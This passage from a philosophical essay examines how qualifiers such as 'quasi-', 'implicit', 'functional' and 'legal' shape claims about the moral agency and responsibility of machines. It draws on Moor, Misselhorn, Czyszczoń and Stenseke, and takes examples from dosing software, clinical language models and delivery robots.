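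A hospital might hold its dosing program quasi-responsible by adopting a rule that after any overdose, staff stop using the program until someone has examined its records, corrected it and retested it. The rule helps prevent another overdose whether or not the program understands anything. Quasi-responsibility can therefore serve much of the practical purpose of responsibility. It won't satisfy a family looking for someone who deserves blame, because calling the program quasi-responsible doesn't mean it deserves blame.

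The prefix "quasi-" also protects Stahl from Darwall's objection to justifying blame by its good effects, because calling a program quasi-responsible doesn't imply that it deserves anything. If people drop the prefix, the objection applies again. They may not notice the change, because "responsible" already has a harmless causal sense, as when we say that ice was responsible for a crash. A juror could accept that the program was responsible for the overdose in this sense, and then agree that the company wasn't responsible, without noticing that she had moved from cause to blame.

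### Moor's four grades

James Moor puts adjectives in front of "ethical agent" to mark four grades, which he sets out in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Most of the examples below come from Czyszczoń's discussion of the scale:

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | What it does has good or bad consequences | A digital watch that helps its wearer to be punctual |
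| Implicit ethical agent | It responds automatically in ways that designers chose for ethical reasons | An aircraft system that warns of high ground |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general ethical principles to different situations | "Jeremy", a research prototype that calculates which action is best |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements about a wide range of situations, and has consciousness, intentions and free will | An ordinary adult |

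A machine can belong to more than one grade, and Moor allows that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Unlike the term "moral factor" on its own, his scale separates the watch from Jeremy.

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, defends the explicit grade as a real kind of moral agency, which she calls functional. A functional moral agent must recognise what matters morally in a situation, and its behaviour must result from processing that information. She places it between Kant's self-interested shopkeeper and a person who acts from duty. Her example is a chatbot that recognises when a user is in a mental crisis and offers help.

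The word "functional" greatly weakens the claim. Misselhorn denies that the chatbot is responsible for what it does, and she thinks it has its status only because people interpret its output in a certain way. If human beings died out and the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, whereas the last surviving person still would be. Because the chatbot's status depends on human interpreters, it is closer to Coeckelbergh's "virtual" responsibility than to anything in Himma.

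The term also doesn't help Misselhorn decide who should answer for a machine's actions. She discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, in which software displays a message saying that the human operator is responsible for an attack and prompts him to accept this by entering his name and duty number. Misselhorn doubts that pushing a button is enough to transfer responsibility to him. He may have no information except what the weapon supplies, and few people can watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds. Her argument depends on what the operator can know and control, so it would be equally strong if nobody called the weapon a moral agent of any kind.

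Moor's scale also measures how a machine handles ethics, which is a poor guide to how much harm it might do. The Y2K bug, a fault that threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000, had no ethical principles built in, yet could have disrupted whole economies. Czyszczoń therefore keeps the scale but adds what he calls a relational–contextual dimension, to account for how machines, users and institutions are connected. Suppose two clinics use the same language model to suggest treatments. Doctors at one check every suggestion, while doctors at the other defer to the model because it writes fluently. Moor would give the model the same grade in both, although patients at the second clinic are in more danger.

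Czyszczoń uses his ratings of complexity, autonomy and predictability to capture such differences. Autonomy in his sense depends on how much people have delegated to the machine, and predictability depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Complexity is a property of the system alone, so his scheme is only partly relational. Even so, a regulator would learn more about the two clinics from it than from Moor's grades.

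### What happens to the qualifiers

Most English adjectives work like "electric" in "electric car", which is a kind of car, so people will naturally take an "implicit ethical agent" to be a kind of ethical agent. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that Moor's weaker agents aren't agents at all. If so, Moor's adjectives should work like "counterfeit" in "counterfeit money", which isn't money. Moor defended the weaker grades by saying that we would otherwise ignore an important ethical aspect of machines, but we can acknowledge that aspect by calling the machines moral factors.

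Even specialists drop the adjectives that distinguish limited kinds of ethical agent from full ones. Czyszczoń says that the way implicit ethical agents, such as the aircraft warning system, make and enforce decisions "justifies speaking of moral agency, even if the system lacks consciousness or moral understanding". He omits "implicit" here, although the warning system is two grades below a full ethical agent. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) describes a similar shift in other recent work, which starts from the plausible claim that AI systems are agents because they can do things, then analyses them as moral agents like human beings.

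Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish three roles that artificial systems can play: they can have effects, act on someone's behalf, or act autonomously. Fabio Tollon accepts the first two descriptions but has reservations about the third, because "autonomous" has two meanings. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can operate without much human control, while moral philosophers use the word for something that makes people responsible. A robotic vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but a reader who has the philosophers' sense in mind could wrongly think it is responsible for what it does.

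These few texts don't show how often people drop or misread qualifiers. Some writers use Moor's grades to restore a missing qualifier. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, for instance, starts from the loose phrase "ethical robot" and uses the grades to examine how close such a robot comes to moral agency.

Some qualifiers are also less likely to be dropped than others. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the ability of legal persons to create, change or end rights and duties through their actions, even unintentionally. "Legal" is likely to stay in place because statutes and courts determine what follows from it, and lawyers would correct a colleague who left it out. No institution decides what follows from being a functional moral agent, so "functional" is probably easier to drop. "Moral factor"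 can be shortened without misleading anyone, because only "factor" is left.

### Joining capacities and practices

Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, uses "moral agent" without a qualifier and tries to improve the theory of what one is. He contrasts starting with a list of capacities, typically rationality, autonomy and consciousness, and checking whether a being has them, with starting from a particular practice, such as friendship. In the second method, a philosopher finds out what participants expect of one another, then asks which capacities someone needs to take part. The first method gives the same answer in every context, while the second better explains why we expect things of a close friend that it would be odd to expect of a stranger.

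Definitions based on capacities and definitions based on human relations usually agree about human adults, but each can include someone the other excludes. Enslaved people had the capacities of moral agents, though the societies that enslaved them refused to recognise it. A user may treat an AI companion as a moral agent even though it may lack those capacities.

Stenseke's solution is that capacities and practices construct each other over the history of the species and of cultures, as a child grows up, and in everyday interactions. McGeer had already argued that practices influence capacities. Stenseke gives equal weight to the influence of capacities on practices, which can keep a practice stable or force people to revise it. For example, parents ask a child for better reasons as she learns to give them. He had presented an earlier version of the idea in *Towards a Transrelational Theory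 of Moral Agency* (2023) as an extension of the relational view.

This explains well why capacities and practices usually match, but it is less clear which should take precedence when they don't. In the case of slavery, the practice was wrong and had to change. If the user of the AI companion should likewise stop treating it as a moral agent because it lacks the capacities, then capacities decide both cases, and the combined account gives the same verdicts as the traditional one. If the companion could instead become a moral agent because enough people treated it as one, Stenseke would have to explain why the slaveholders' practice didn't also decide whether enslaved people were moral agents.

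He could answer that a practice can help create capacities but can't cancel those that someone already has. That would deal with both cases consistently. It would also limit which machines a practice could turn into moral agents, since only a machine that learns from how people treat it could gain capacities from their expectations.

Stenseke doesn't claim that present machines qualify, because he thinks people's dealings with them are not yet regular and stable enough to support norms like those between human beings. For now, he advises engineers to fit machines to the practices in which they will work instead of trying to copy human moral agency. For example, engineers can design a machine's autonomy so that operators can oversee it and step in.

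He also suggests that people and machines might develop new kinds of relationships, which we shouldn't judge by the standards of human ones. For example, residents of a town with delivery robots could work out over time what they expect of them, perhaps that a robot gives way to pedestrians, reports every collision and avoids a street after complaints. They could hold the company to those expectations while disagreeing about what a moral agent is.
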